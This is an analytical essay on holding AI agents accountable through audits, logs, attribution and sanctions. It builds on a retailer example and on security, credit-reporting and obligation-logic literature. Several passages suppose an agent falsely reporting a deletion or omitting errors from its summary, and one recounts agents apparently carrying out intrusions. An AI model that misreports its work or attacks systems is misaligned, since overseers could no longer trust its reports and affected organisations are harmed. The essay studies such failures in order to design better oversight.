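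Emergencies are another case, because a rule that usually makes sense may need an exception that software cannot recognise. A doctor normally cannot access another practice's patient records. If she needs to treat one of that practice's patients urgently, she could get temporary access by giving her medical ID and a short description of the emergency. The system logs both, and auditors review the log periodically. A doctor who invents an emergency risks legal and professional consequences, which protects patients' privacy without delaying treatment.

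A third difficulty is that people often haven't agreed on the rule. Feigenbaum and colleagues imagine a user who sends a friend a photo and asks him not to post it online. If he starts to upload it, a warning says that the sender will hear about it if he continues. He may go ahead because he is posting to a small, well-managed site that he knows she would accept. A system that blocked every upload would have enforced her request as worded, which only roughly matched what she wanted.

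Finally, checking every act in advance can take too much work. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell search engines which pages they should not index. Nothing stops a search engine's crawler, the program that collects the pages, from ignoring the file. But the site's access logs record which crawlers visited which pages, so the site can bar an offender, and a breach by a reputable search engine makes the news. This example comes closest to AI agents because the rule-breaker is a program, though the company that runs it gets the bad publicity.

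In each of the four cases, a monitor could block something, but it would block the wrong things or cost too much. None of the four is a duty to act, such as the retailer's deletion rule. Feigenbaum and colleagues say their list is illustrative, and such duties belong on it too.

They also acknowledge the weaknesses of accountability. People have often circumvented the watermarks that publishers use to trace copies of their works. Proving that a company kept its privacy policy may require a record of every mouse click, which itself threatens privacy. They also cite Sloan and Warner's finding that the social and legal incentives to maintain accountable systems were inadequate. An organisation that pays for detailed logs may be creating evidence that others can use against it.

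### Locks, police and courts

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson argues for accountability by comparing computers with houses. He writes that security outside computing depends on value, locks and punishment. A burglar weighs the value of the goods against the risk of punishment, which is the cost of the punishment multiplied by its probability. If the goods are worth $1,000 and the burglar has a one-in-fifty chance of a sentence he would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected cost is $2,000, so the burglary isn't worth it even if the lock is easy to pick.

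Locks still matter because they make a break-in more trouble, which keeps out casual intruders. A bank's safe deposit box gives near-perfect protection, but it is expensive and inconvenient, so people use one only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. Lampson concludes that real-world security depends more on police than on locks, and therefore that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

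Lampson later made recovery a larger part of the argument. *Retroactive Security* (2013) attributes the security of the financial system mainly to banks' ability to undo almost any transaction. Lampson would keep access control but make it much coarser, arguing that simple controls are more reliable and less intrusive.

Lampson uses the burglar as an everyday comparison and gives no crime figures to show that prison deters more burglaries than locks prevent. He says the comparison fails in national security, where avoiding mistakes becomes more important because the stakes are higher and no police or courts can reach the attackers. Recovery is also limited, because backups can restore damaged data but cannot restore secrecy. The gym in the Australian case could correct most of its bookings, but the retailer could not make a card number secret again once an outsider had learned it.

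The comparison is even weaker for duties to act. After a burglary, the householder comes home to a broken window and calls the police. When an agent leaves a copy in a folder, nothing is missing and the customer has no way of knowing, so the probability of punishment depends almost entirely on whether someone checks.

### Credit reporting as a test

Weitzner and colleagues cited a working example, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which regulates credit bureaus. These companies collect records of people's borrowing and sell reports on them to lenders and others. According to Weitzner and colleagues, the Act protects privacy by restricting the use of the data instead of its collection. Bureaus can analyse the data almost without limit to produce a credit score, but clients may use the result only for credit or employment decisions, not for marketing.

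The Act backs these limits with penalties and lets consumers see the data that a bureau holds about them. A lender or employer that turns someone down because of a report must justify the decision by citing the specific data, a disclosure that Alice did not get. If the data are wrong, the consumer can demand a correction, and a bureau that fails to make one faces further penalties. Weitzner and colleagues considered this approach a success over about 40 years and a model for other large systems.

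In *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, the legal scholar Chris Jay Hoofnagle draws the opposite lesson. He accepts that regulating use brought more transparency and fairer procedures, but denies that it brought adequate accountability. Credit bureaus have no direct relationship with the people in their files, who cannot take their business elsewhere. The Act also shielded bureaus that complied with it from defamation suits, which removed another reason to be careful.

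Much of his evidence comes from cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In 2000 it sued all three major credit bureaus for failing to answer their phones. Experian and Trans Union had missed more than a million calls, and Equifax had missed hundreds of thousands. The companies paid fines and agreed to audits, but a year later Equifax had to pay again for the same failure. Equifax also settled a case over selling data to a firm that resold it to companies marketing to people in financial distress. Trans Union sold data for marketing lists and then argued that restricting such sales violated its right to free speech.

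Hoofnagle also disputes that the Act regulates only use. Before 1970, bureaus collected rumours about people's drinking, sexual orientation and encounters with the police, and some investigators made up damaging information. The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and bureaus must delete disputed items that they cannot verify. Since nobody can verify gossip, bureaus largely stopped collecting it. Hoofnagle therefore sees the Act as limiting collection too, and one of the Act's clearest improvements came from that limit.

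The best figures on the accuracy of credit reports come from an FTC study that helped 1,001 consumers check their reports and dispute possible errors. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) shows that 26 percent alleged a material error, meaning one serious enough to affect a credit score. Hoofnagle gives this figure as the share who actually had such an error.

| Result for the 1,001 consumers | Number | Share |
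|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 52 | 5% |

Each side can find support in these results. The CDIA, the credit-reporting industry's trade association, emphasises that "just" five percent of consumers had errors that could make them pay more. When the FTC announced them, it pointed out that four out of five consumers who filed disputes got some change to their reports, which is fairly good evidence that the right to a correction works for people who use it.

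However, the consumers in the study had help, and many others would never have checked their reports. A year later, the FTC's researchers interviewed 121 participants who had disputed at least one item without getting it changed. Thirty-seven accepted that the bureau had been right, but 84 still believed their reports contained an error, and half of those planned to give up. Forty percent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them it was leaving the item unchanged. These figures rely on the consumers' own recollections, and some consumers may also have been wrong about the disputed item.

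On balance, the record supports Hoofnagle's criticism more than the claim of success. Four decades after the law demanded maximum possible accuracy, one consumer in five had an error that a dispute could correct, which should not have happened if the threat of penalties had made bureaus careful in advance. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the Act, so the figures cannot show that accountability had no effect. The FTC's cases also show that an authority could find violations and penalise them. But Equifax had to pay twice for unanswered phones, which suggests that the first fine was too small.

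The study also contains a more encouraging result for duties to act. When a consumer disputes an item, the bureau must carry out a reasonable investigation or delete the item within thirty days, which resembles the retailer's deletion rule. The FTC checked 202 consumers' reports a year after bureaus had changed them and found that a removed item had reappeared for only two consumers. Since 1996 the law has required data suppliers to correct, delete or permanently block items they find inaccurate, so blocking may explain part of this result. The items also had the unusual advantage that a particular person knew about each one and had a reason to check it again.

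### Access first, justification later

Security researchers turned the same idea into a formal procedure. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which users always receive the data they ask for, but an authority may audit them later and demand a proof that a policy permitted what they did. This suits settings where data pass between organisations and no trusted component can check every request as it happens.

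Users keep logs so that they can prove at an audit that they met a policy's conditions. If a policy allows some action only between 4:00 and 4:30 in the afternoon, for example, a user who acts at 4:10 without logging it can't later prove that the condition held. A log entry therefore contains the action, the conditions that a trusted part of the system certified at the time, and any obligations that the user performed or promised to perform.

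One of their examples is a policy that lets people aged 21 or over have an alcoholic drink if they pay $10. A customer logs a payment and then a beer, together with certified facts about her age and the drink. A program can then check her proof that the policy allowed the drink. The policy language distinguishes obligations that must be met once from those that must be met every time. If the payment is due every time, she cannot use one payment to justify two beers.

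The audit also covers duties with deadlines. Where S(a) is the log of user a, the user passes the check for an action only if the following holds for every obligation o that the user recorded with it:

o has expired ⇒ o ∈ S(a)

Once an obligation's deadline has passed, the log must show that the user fulfilled it. If the retailer used this system, the entry for Monday's export would include a promise to delete the copy within 24 hours. An audit on Monday afternoon would find nothing wrong, but one at eleven on Tuesday would fail the user because the log would show no deletion.

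An audit can trace permissions that pass from one person to another. If Bob acts on a permission that Alice sent him, he can cite her message in his proof, and Alice must then show that she was entitled to send it. The authority adds Alice to the list of people to audit and continues until everyone has justified their part or someone has failed to do so. Cederquist and colleagues show that this procedure always ends.

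The procedure depends on secure logs and on how much the authority can observe. A user who breaks a policy without leaving evidence will pass the audit. The formal system also attaches no consequence to a failed audit, so it provides only detection and part of attribution. The researchers' later paper, *Audit-based compliance control* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2007), recommends the approach for settings such as small groups that create and manage documents together. Members of such a group presumably know one another and have reasons to stay on good terms.

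For wider use, someone has to make sure that a failed audit has consequences. Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, propose to deter unauthorised use with audits and penalties. In their scheme, a trust management system, which decides whom to trust with what, releases data only to users who work on auditable systems and are subject to a penalty if an audit finds a violation.

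The scheme therefore starts by denying the data to anyone it could not later hold to account. Users who obtain the data are then free to act. Etalle and Winsborough describe their approach as complementary to prevention, and here the two depend on each other. If anyone could obtain the data, people who could not be held to account could misuse it without penalty.

The credit-reporting law, though the leading example of accountability, also requires a check before access. Under the section on *Compliance procedures* in the U.S. Code (2011), those who want to use credit reports must identify themselves, certify their purpose and promise not to use the information for anything else. Before a bureau gives a new user a report, it must make a reasonable effort to verify the user's identity and purpose. Lampson's *Usable Security* (2009) recommends a similar restriction for computer networks, which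 is to accept risky inputs only from parties one can punish.

The retailer could build such a gate with an ordinary monitor that permits exports only to couriers that keep logs and have signed a contract with penalties. It is less clear what a similar test would require of the support agent.

### What the rule-breaker has to be like

The people and companies in these examples share several characteristics, which their authors mostly take for granted. The argument for accountability needs a rule-breaker with all of them:

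- The rule-breaker is identifiable, or at least within reach of a penalty. The doctor leaves her ID in the log, and Apple's customer leaves a name in the file. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that a penalty does not always require a name, as long as it makes the violator worse off. Lampson's example is email from strangers that comes with a pledge, so that the sender gives a dollar to charity if the recipient clicks a link. The recipient never needs to learn who the sender is, but the dollar still has to come from the sender.
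- The rule-breaker lasts until the consequences arrive. Audits and lawsuits look back over months or years. The FTC could make Equifax pay a second time because the same company still existed, with the same phones to answer. In the retailer's case, the agent's process ended at eleven on Monday, almost a day before the deadline for deleting the copy.
- The rule-breaker can foresee the penalty and act differently because of it. Lampson's burglar estimates the risk before choosing a house. A doctor who had never heard of the audits would have no reason to think twice about inventing an emergency, however severe the punishment.
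- The rule-breaker has something to lose, and it is worth more than the breach. This might be money, a licence, freedom or a good name. Bad publicity restrains a reputable search engine, but an anonymous crawler can ignore robots.txt and return under another address if a site bars it. A large company may also have plenty to lose and still break the rule, if the fine is smaller than the cost of hiring people to answer the phones.

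## Detecting a missed duty and finding whose failure it was

The retailer cannot hold anyone accountable for the undeleted file until it has noticed the file and worked out whose failure it was. Both steps are harder than for a forbidden act. If the agent had sent a card number to the courier, the log would record the call's time, destination and login. An agent that fails to delete a file adds nothing to the log, which then looks the same as the log of an agent that had nothing to delete.

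### What a checker needs in order to notice an omission

Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, set two conditions for monitoring a duty. It must be clear when someone has fulfilled the duty, and equally clear when someone has failed to. The second condition requires a deadline, which the retailer's deletion rule has. They write a duty as:

obl(s, a, O, [tₛ, tₑ])

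Here s is whoever must act, a is the action, O is the list of things the action applies to, and the brackets hold the start and end of the allowed period. A duty can be pending, fulfilled, violated or invalid. It is invalid if its deadline had already passed when someone assigned it.

A checker starts from a list of pending duties. In this model the list fills itself, because each rule that permits an action also lists the duties that the action creates. The retailer's rule for exports might look like this:

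export(agent, copy) ← agent may read the record : {obl(agent, delete, copy, [now, now + 24 hours])}

The monitor checks the condition after the arrow. If the monitor allows the export, it adds the duty after the colon to the list, so nobody has to remember to record it.

The duty to tell the customer is harder to list, because it arises from a fault rather than from an action the monitor allows. If nobody records the fault, the list stays empty and 72 hours pass without an alarm. Irwin and colleagues left duties that arise from unexpected events, such as a server crash, to future work.

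The checker also needs a complete log and a clock that runs independently of the agent, since nothing else happens at 10:20 on Tuesday to prompt a check. Errors in the log have opposite effects on prohibitions and duties. If an entry is lost, a forbidden export may go unnoticed, but a completed deletion will look like a breach. A false entry could make an innocent agent look guilty of an export or hide its failure to delete something. Anyone who faces a penalty for a missed duty is therefore tempted to add false entries, and a log that only protects old entries against alteration won't prevent that.

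The checker needs evidence of the result from a source other than the agent, and somebody has to decide what the right result is. *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations* (Pontual, 2011) gives an example from American health privacy rules. A hospital that receives a patient's request to amend a medical record has 60 days to correct the record or give the patient its reasons for refusing. A checker that looked only for a changed record would report a breach whenever a hospital properly refused.

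### Monday's deletion, step by step

For the 24-hour rule, the retailer's check could work as follows:

1. At 10:20 on Monday, the monitor allows the export and lists the duty, with an identifier for the copy and its location.
2. Until the session ends at eleven, the monitor logs every deletion call, and the storage system separately records whether each deletion succeeded.
3. At 10:20 on Tuesday, the clock starts a check. The checker looks for the deletion in the log, then uses its own login to look in the folder.
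4. The checker compares the two results. It marks the duty fulfilled or violated, or passes an unclear case to a person.

| | The file is gone | The file is still there |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows a deletion | The agent probably kept the rule | Breach: the deletion failed, removed another file or never happened, or someone restored the copy |
| The log shows no deletion | Someone else removed the file, or the log is incomplete | Breach: probably nobody tried to delete the file |

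Suppose the agent ends Monday's session by telling the manager that it has deleted the copy, but the file is still there on Tuesday. The model may have reported the deletion without making the call. It may have made the call, received an error and left the error out of its summary. Or the call may have deleted another file with a similar name. An investigator could identify a missing call from the monitor's log and a failed one from the storage system's record. Checking the folder would be enough to detect the problem in all three cases, but not to explain it.

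A manager who reads only the summary would probably catch none of them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts discussed such risks. It warns that a supervisor may see only the final output when the events that matter happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task. The agent may also give a confident account that encourages the supervisor to trust it too readily.

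A false report could defeat a formal audit too. Under the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues, a user passes once the log shows they met each expired duty. If the agent could write the log entry itself, it could pass by falsely reporting a deletion, so the storage system should write the entry instead.

The workshop gathered expert opinion and did not measure how often agents report work they haven't done. The retailer could find the rate for its own agent fairly easily by comparing the agent's reports with the contents of the folder over a few hundred sessions. Another company's rate might not apply, since that company's model, tools and instructions would differ.

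Checking the folder has limits too. The agent might have made a second copy elsewhere while preparing the export, and the checker will miss it unless the monitor lists a duty for every copy. The retailer also has to decide whether a file still in a recycle bin or last night's backup counts as deleted. Jenkins and colleagues argue more generally that accountability requires defining what counts as a breach.

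Jenkins and colleagues note that another company may also control the logs the retailer needs. They also describe a conflict between tracing and privacy. A medical agent must be open to audit, for example, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. If the retailer's log kept the customer's address after the file was deleted, it could defeat the purpose of the deletion rule, so the log should identify the copy without storing its contents. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access to incident records by role and setting different retention periods for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need.

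### Arranging duties so that each failure has an owner

Finding the file on Tuesday doesn't show who failed, because the manager may have tried to delete it on Monday evening and been blocked by the system. Irwin and colleagues address this problem in advance by restricting which duties a system may assign.

A system's state is called accountable if everyone with a pending duty will be permitted to perform it, as long as everyone else performs theirs. In such a state, anyone who misses a duty had permission to perform it unless someone else had already failed. The first to fail is therefore responsible for that failure and for whatever results from it.

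The proviso about everyone else avoids two unworkable policies. A very cautious monitor would allow an action only if nothing could remove the permission needed to perform the resulting duty. It might stop a chief executive from editing a file because the board could dismiss her in the next five minutes. A very optimistic monitor would allow the action if any sequence of events could supply that permission. It might let a mailroom worker take on a duty that only the chief executive can perform, because the board could appoint him to that job in the next five minutes.

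The monitor does not always have to refuse a request that would remove a permission someone needs to carry out a duty. If Bob wants to delete Alice's account, the system could first transfer her duties to him or cancel them.

Accountability has a strong form and a weak form. Let allowed(s, a, t) mean that some rule permits s to perform action a at time t. Each form sets a requirement for every pending duty, which must hold however the others schedule their own duties within the time allowed:

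strong: allowed(s, a, t) for every t from tₛ to tₑ

weak: allowed(s, a, tₑ)

In one example, Alice must read a file between times 10 and 20, and Bob has from time 5 to time 15 to give her permission. Alice might try at time 12 and fail, although Bob has done nothing wrong because he has until time 15. The state is therefore not strongly accountable, but it is weakly accountable because Alice can read the file at time 20 unless Bob has neglected his duty.

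The difference could matter to the retailer if the storage system locks the copy until the courier releases it, which the courier must do by six o'clock on Monday evening. The manager has until 10:20 on Tuesday to delete the copy, so the state is weakly accountable, but a manager who works only on Monday afternoons might still be unable to delete it in time. Irwin and colleagues recommend the strong form where people have commitments that the system doesn't know about, as in a company with flexible hours. The weak form might be enough on a military base, where everyone can be expected to be available when the policy requires it.

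They also mention an even weaker form, which guarantees permission only at some moment during the period. A person might miss that moment, but an automated agent could keep checking whether the action had become possible, so this form might suit a support agent that runs all day.

The definition has a gap when the duty falls on an AI agent, because it covers only permissions. Winsborough and colleagues leave the other resources that a duty requires to future work. Monday's agent might have had permission to delete the copy until Tuesday morning, but no process was left running to delete it. The formal test would classify the state as accountable and put the agent at fault, even though the retailer had given the duty to a program it was about to switch off. The test would give a more useful result if the retailer assigned the duty to the manager, or to a program that keeps running until the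 deadline.

### How much computation the check takes

The monitor has to run this check whenever an action would create a duty. If there is no limit on what the rules can express, no program can answer correctly in every case. Irwin and colleagues prove this by imagining a system whose state contains a computer program and whose only action runs that program by one step. Each step creates a duty to run the next one. If the program ever stops, the next duty becomes impossible to perform. A general test for accountability would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do.

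The check becomes much easier if a system meets three conditions. Performing a duty must never create another duty, no one may ever lose a permission, and the order of two permitted actions must not affect the result. Companies often withdraw permissions, so Irwin and colleagues also studied a more realistic system that stores a table of who may do what to which object. Pontual later studied systems that attach permissions to roles, such as developer or manager.

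In the table below, n is the number of pending duties and m is the size of the policy. The formulas show how the work grows with n and m. "Co-NP-hard" means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

| System | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| All three conditions hold | n²m | nm |
| Only two of the three hold | Co-NP-hard | Co-NP-hard |
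| Permission table, where performing a duty never creates another | n⁴m² | Co-NP-hard |
| Permissions attached to roles (Pontual) | n² log n × m | Co-NP-hard |

The results for the permission table correct the version that Irwin, Yu and Winsborough published in 2006. Their original method for the strong form never approved an unaccountable state, but it rejected some accountable ones. For example, an action might require either permission r₁ or permission r₂. One pending duty will remove r₁ and grant r₂, another will do the reverse, and either could come last. Neither permission is guaranteed, but whichever duty comes last will leave one of them in place. Winsborough and colleagues also withdrew a method they had promised for the weak form, after finding that it too rejected some accountable states and that the exact problem is co-NP-hard.

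The strong form may still be fast enough to use. Pontual's program took less than eight milliseconds, even with very large policies and sets of duties (he calls a set of more than 2,000 duties large). His tools for the weak form handled many cases with between 200 and 2,000 duties, as long as duties that depended on each other did not overlap too much.

AI agents that delegate work are a harder case, because one agent's duty to complete a task can create duties for several others. Pontual found efficient methods for restricted versions of these chains of duties. In unrestricted chains, duties can form a cycle and keep creating each other forever.

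### When several duties fail together

If only one duty is missed in an accountable state, the person who missed it is at fault. But one missed duty can cause another. In Pontual's example, Bob has a duty to make Alice a developer, and Alice has a duty to write some code once she has that role. Bob falls ill and does nothing, so Alice misses her duty as well. The count of missed duties would be the same for both, although Alice never had permission to write the code.

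*Assigning responsibility for failed obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2008) proposes a method for tracing such failures to their source. It introduces the problem with a harder example. Carol, a manager, has to send her boss a situation report. Alice and Bob work for her, and each has a duty to prepare one. Neither does, so Carol has nothing to send.

The method looks for the smallest set of earlier duties that people had permission to perform but did not, and that would have enabled Carol to send her report if they had. If Carol needed both drafts, the set must include both Alice's duty and Bob's. If one draft would have been enough, either duty is a complete answer by itself, and who depended on whom does not determine which to choose.

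Winsborough and colleagues consider it dubious management to blame Alice and Bob equally, even if it may seem fair, and think this approach would not work when one failure leads to many others. Preparing situation reports might be Alice's main responsibility but only a training exercise for Bob. Or Alice might have had a family emergency and left the report to Bob after he assured her that he would prepare it.

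They therefore assign responsibility as duties arise, before anything has gone wrong. Each organisation can choose its own rule, such as giving responsibility to the person with the earliest duty that ensures a later one can go ahead. Under that rule, if Alice received her assignment on Monday and Bob received his on Tuesday, Alice would be responsible for Carol's report and at fault if it failed. Any rule must hold people responsible for a later duty if their own duties are strictly necessary for it, and must not hold them responsible if their duties cannot affect it.

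Responsibility doesn't always mean fault. If Alice had prepared her draft and Carol had forgotten to send it, Alice would still have been responsible for making the report possible, but the fault would be Carol's. The main benefit of assigning responsibility early is probably that Alice knows in advance what she will be held responsible for. This doesn't guarantee a fair result, since under the rule about the earliest duty she would still get the blame after a family emergency unless someone had recorded that Bob took over.

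### Two sub-agents and a supervising agent

The retailer could face the same problem if a supervising agent delegated the work to sub-agents. Suppose the supervising agent must certify by 10:20 on Tuesday that the copy is gone, and the system accepts a certificate only with a recent listing of the folder attached. At 10:20 on Monday, the supervising agent tells sub-agent A to delete the copy and produce the listing. At 10:40, it gives sub-agent B the same task as a backup. Neither sub-agent does the task, so the supervising agent cannot submit the certificate.

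If both sub-agents had the permissions they needed, A is at fault under the rule about the earliest duty. If A never had permission to delete files, its duty doesn't count and B is at fault. If neither had permission, no missed duty by a sub-agent explains the failure, and the retailer should ask why the monitor accepted duties that nobody could perform. If the supervising agent could have deleted the copy and made the listing itself, it had the means to meet its own duty and is at fault.

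Whoever delegates a duty may also be partly responsible if it is missed. *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility*, by Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues, distinguishes several aspects of responsibility for violating an obligation, including causal responsibility. A supervising agent that chose a sub-agent that lacked the permissions for the task would have helped cause the failure, even though it was the sub-agent that did not act.

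After such a failure, the retailer also has to deal with any duties that the failure has made impossible. Otherwise Tuesday's checks will report several breaches that all result from it. Pontual describes how administrators can restore an accountable state by removing, reassigning or replacing duties, using a tool that identifies which duties they may need to consider.

Once the retailer knows that sub-agent A failed, it knows which part of its software to repair. To hold anyone accountable, it must also connect the agent to a person or an organisation.

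### From the agent to a legal person

Finding whose failure it was may be fairly simple within the retailer, as long as each manager has a separate login. It is much harder when an unknown party's agent causes the trouble. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technical standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other can show that an agent exists and had access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act. The paper proposes a registry that would tie each agent to a legal person, but lists empirical validation among its open questions.

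He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, divide the problem into linking an action to an agent and linking that agent to its "principal", the person or organisation legally responsible for it. They argue that watching an agent closely is not enough, because one could observe everything an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue.

According to He and colleagues, companies that sell identity systems for agents usually register every agent to a named sponsor. Their own proposal, from July 2026, describes a Chinese state system that hides the owner's name from everyone the agent deals with. It works as follows:

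1. The owner proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body.
2. The Center links that number to a cryptographic key for each agent that the owner registers. It therefore knows which agents belong together but not who owns them, while the ministry knows the owner but not the agents.
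3. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service stores the proof without learning who that person is.
4. To identify the owner, a legal authority must compel the Center to give up the reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name.

If an agent registered in this way defrauded the retailer, the stored proof would show which agent made the call, but the retailer could not look up the agent's owner. He et al. acknowledge that a victim can seek redress only by getting the authorities to start a trace.

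The owner's privacy depends on law and organisation. Both bodies belong to the same state, and nothing technical prevents an authority from misusing its power to compel them. Each body keeps its own log, and no overseer can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate to reveal a name would resist abuse better. Several of them work for organisations involved in the system. Their paper reports no measurements of the system's use because it was not due to launch until the third quarter of 2026.

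Even a successful trace may lead to the wrong person. Someone could pay or coerce another person to register agents, and the trace would identify the registrant instead of whoever was behind the fraud. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, as has happened with other real-name systems.

If sub-agents A and B share the supervising agent's connection and key, their proofs are indistinguishable. This hardly matters for finding the owner, because all three agents have the same one. But the retailer could not tell from the proofs which sub-agent had received which duty, so it would need separate internal records to assign fault between them.

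The designers of such a system also have to choose whether to require a proof for each session, each call or each message. More frequent proofs make attribution more reliable, but they let a service link more of an agent's behaviour over time. The Chinese system uses one proof per call at services that require accountability.

This design handles missed duties badly, because an agent that fails to delete a file makes no call and leaves no proof. The retailer could get around this by storing the proof from Monday's export beside the duty to delete the copy in the list of pending duties. It could then trace Tuesday's breach to the agent that made the export, and from there to the agent's owner. The duty to tell the customer might have no such proof, since a fault in the courier's system can create that duty without any call by the agent.

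### The delay between act, discovery and attribution

Detecting a failure and finding who was responsible can take a long time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered an intrusion from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and at least four days after it was discovered, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

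The delay was much longer in an incident on 18 June involving OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the incident in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

The two cases involved different delays. Hugging Face, the affected company, had disclosed the breach before the company that ran the agents identified them. In the Medicare case, part of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the incident. Better logs might help companies discover or attribute a breach sooner, but they don't make a company report what it has found.

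In both incidents, an agent also took an action, which may leave traces where it happened. Without the check at 10:20 on Tuesday, the retailer might not find an undeleted copy for months. A manager who expects failures to stay hidden that long has less reason to prevent them.

The retailer therefore has to keep its evidence for much longer than the duty lasts. If it erased its logs after 30 days, it would have none to examine when a report arrived after twelve weeks. Legal action can take even longer. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face about four months earlier. In that time, the retailer might have replaced the support agent's model and rewritten its instructions, so the agent running when a lawsuit was filed would have little in common with Monday's agent.

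## Whether a sanction can work on an AI agent

Suppose the retailer finds the file on Tuesday and decides that the support agent was at fault. It could cancel the agent's login, rewrite its instructions or take money from a fund set aside for such failures. These measures, which people might all call punishments, work in different ways, and some work only on a target that can foresee a loss and act to avoid it.

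### What counts as a punishment

Feigenbaum and colleagues take their definition of accountability from a formal model by three of them, Joan Feigenbaum, Aaron Jaggard and Rebecca Wright. An entity is accountable for a policy if, whenever it breaks the policy, there is a positive probability that it faces punishment or could face it. "Could face it" covers cases in which an authority can punish but chooses not to, as when the police overlook a minor offence to protect a larger investigation.

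*Accountability and Identifiability* defines accountability without requiring that anyone have a right to punish. It also covers offenders who remain anonymous.

In the model, history is a sequence of events, and each participant has a utility function that assigns a number to a sequence according to how much the participant benefits from it. A participant has been punished if the actual history has lower utility for them than a version without the violation and everything it caused. Events that would have happened anyway stay in both versions.

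In their example, Alice buys a book from a bookshop and Bob steals a rare book from the same shop. Bob then crashes his car into his mailbox. Alice, who doesn't know that the rare book is stolen, buys it from him for $5,000, and later Bob wins $10,000 in a lottery. Without the theft, Alice would not have paid him, but he would still have crashed the car and won the prize. If the crash costs him c, a court fines him F and he cares only about money, the two histories leave him with:

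with the theft and the fine: 10,000 + 5,000 − c − F

without the theft: 10,000 − c

The fine therefore punishes Bob only if F is more than $5,000. If he paid $4,000, he would still be $1,000 better off for having stolen the book. A fine of $6,000 would punish him, even though the lottery prize might leave him richer than he was that morning.

The loss must also happen because of the violation. Charging Bob $25,000 whenever Alice buys a book would make him poorer, but it would not punish him for the theft. Jailing him for stealing a car a year later would not punish him for it either. Similarly, a support manager who loses a bonus because sales fell has not been punished for the undeleted file.

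A court's fine is a mediated punishment, because somebody has to act on the violation. An automatic punishment doesn't require anyone to act, because the violation itself leaves the violator worse off. The standard example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the rule is that people must bid what the item is worth to them, and it is worth $100 to one bidder. If she bids $120 and a rival bids $110, she wins and pays $10 more than the item is worth to her. If she bids $80 and the rival bids $90, she misses an item she could have had for $90. A false bid can leave her worse off but never better off, even if nobody else finds out that she broke the rule.

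The retailer could make the punishment automatic by charging the support team's budget for every hour a file stays in the folder. A forgotten copy would then cost the team money even if nobody noticed it. But the charge for one customer's record would probably be too small to matter, and it would fall on people rather than the agent.

Anyone who applies the model has to decide what the violator values. Feigenbaum and colleagues recognise that people who want to deter violations often don't know this, so the model allows them to use probabilities or a ranking of the most typical preferences. It is fairly safe to assume that Bob would rather keep his money, but there is no equally safe assumption about what a support agent values.

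### Applying the definition to Monday's agent

To punish the support agent, the retailer needs a target that still exists when it applies the penalty. "The agent" could mean the process that ran on Monday, which ended at eleven, or the vendor's model, which also runs for many other companies. It could also mean the retailer's own set-up of instructions, tools and login, which will be started again for the next customer. Only the set-up is much like an offender that persists, and the retailer can rewrite it at any time.

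*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies could give some AI agents legal duties and make them subject to sanctions. The argument covers only persistent agents that remember past interactions and adapt over time. It excludes, for example, a support agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one.

The agent must also have something to lose. Monday's agent owns nothing. The retailer could cancel its login, but whether this makes the agent worse off depends on what one takes its aims to be. If its only aim is to trace the parcel, as instructed, losing the login afterwards does not make it worse off. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AIs without property cannot be deterred because they have nothing to lose, but that AIs with property could be, as people and corporations are.

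Foresight is the easiest condition to meet. A language model can take a penalty into account only if information about it was in the training data or is in the text the model receives during the session. The retailer can supply that text by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, but must do so before the session ends, because later information cannot affect a process that has stopped.

Finally, the penalty has to change what the agent does. Even when behaviour changes, the agent may be responding to the wording of the rule rather than to the penalty itself. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) explains how to tell these apart. Classical deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968, predicts that compliance rises with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and that the wording of the rule makes no difference. A theory based on authority predicts that people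 comply more when a recognised authority orders something than when the same rule is presented as a calculation of costs. According to the paper, earlier research had not systematically tested whether any such theory describes language models.

The retailer could run a test of this kind on its own agent by setting up several hundred practice exports and varying the penalty in the instructions, the stated chance of discovery and the tone. If the agent deleted more copies as the penalty rose, that would be some evidence of deterrence. If it deleted more only when the instructions sounded official, the retailer would have learned how to write a better instruction, which is useful but doesn't require a penalty.

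### Shutting down, revoking access and retraining

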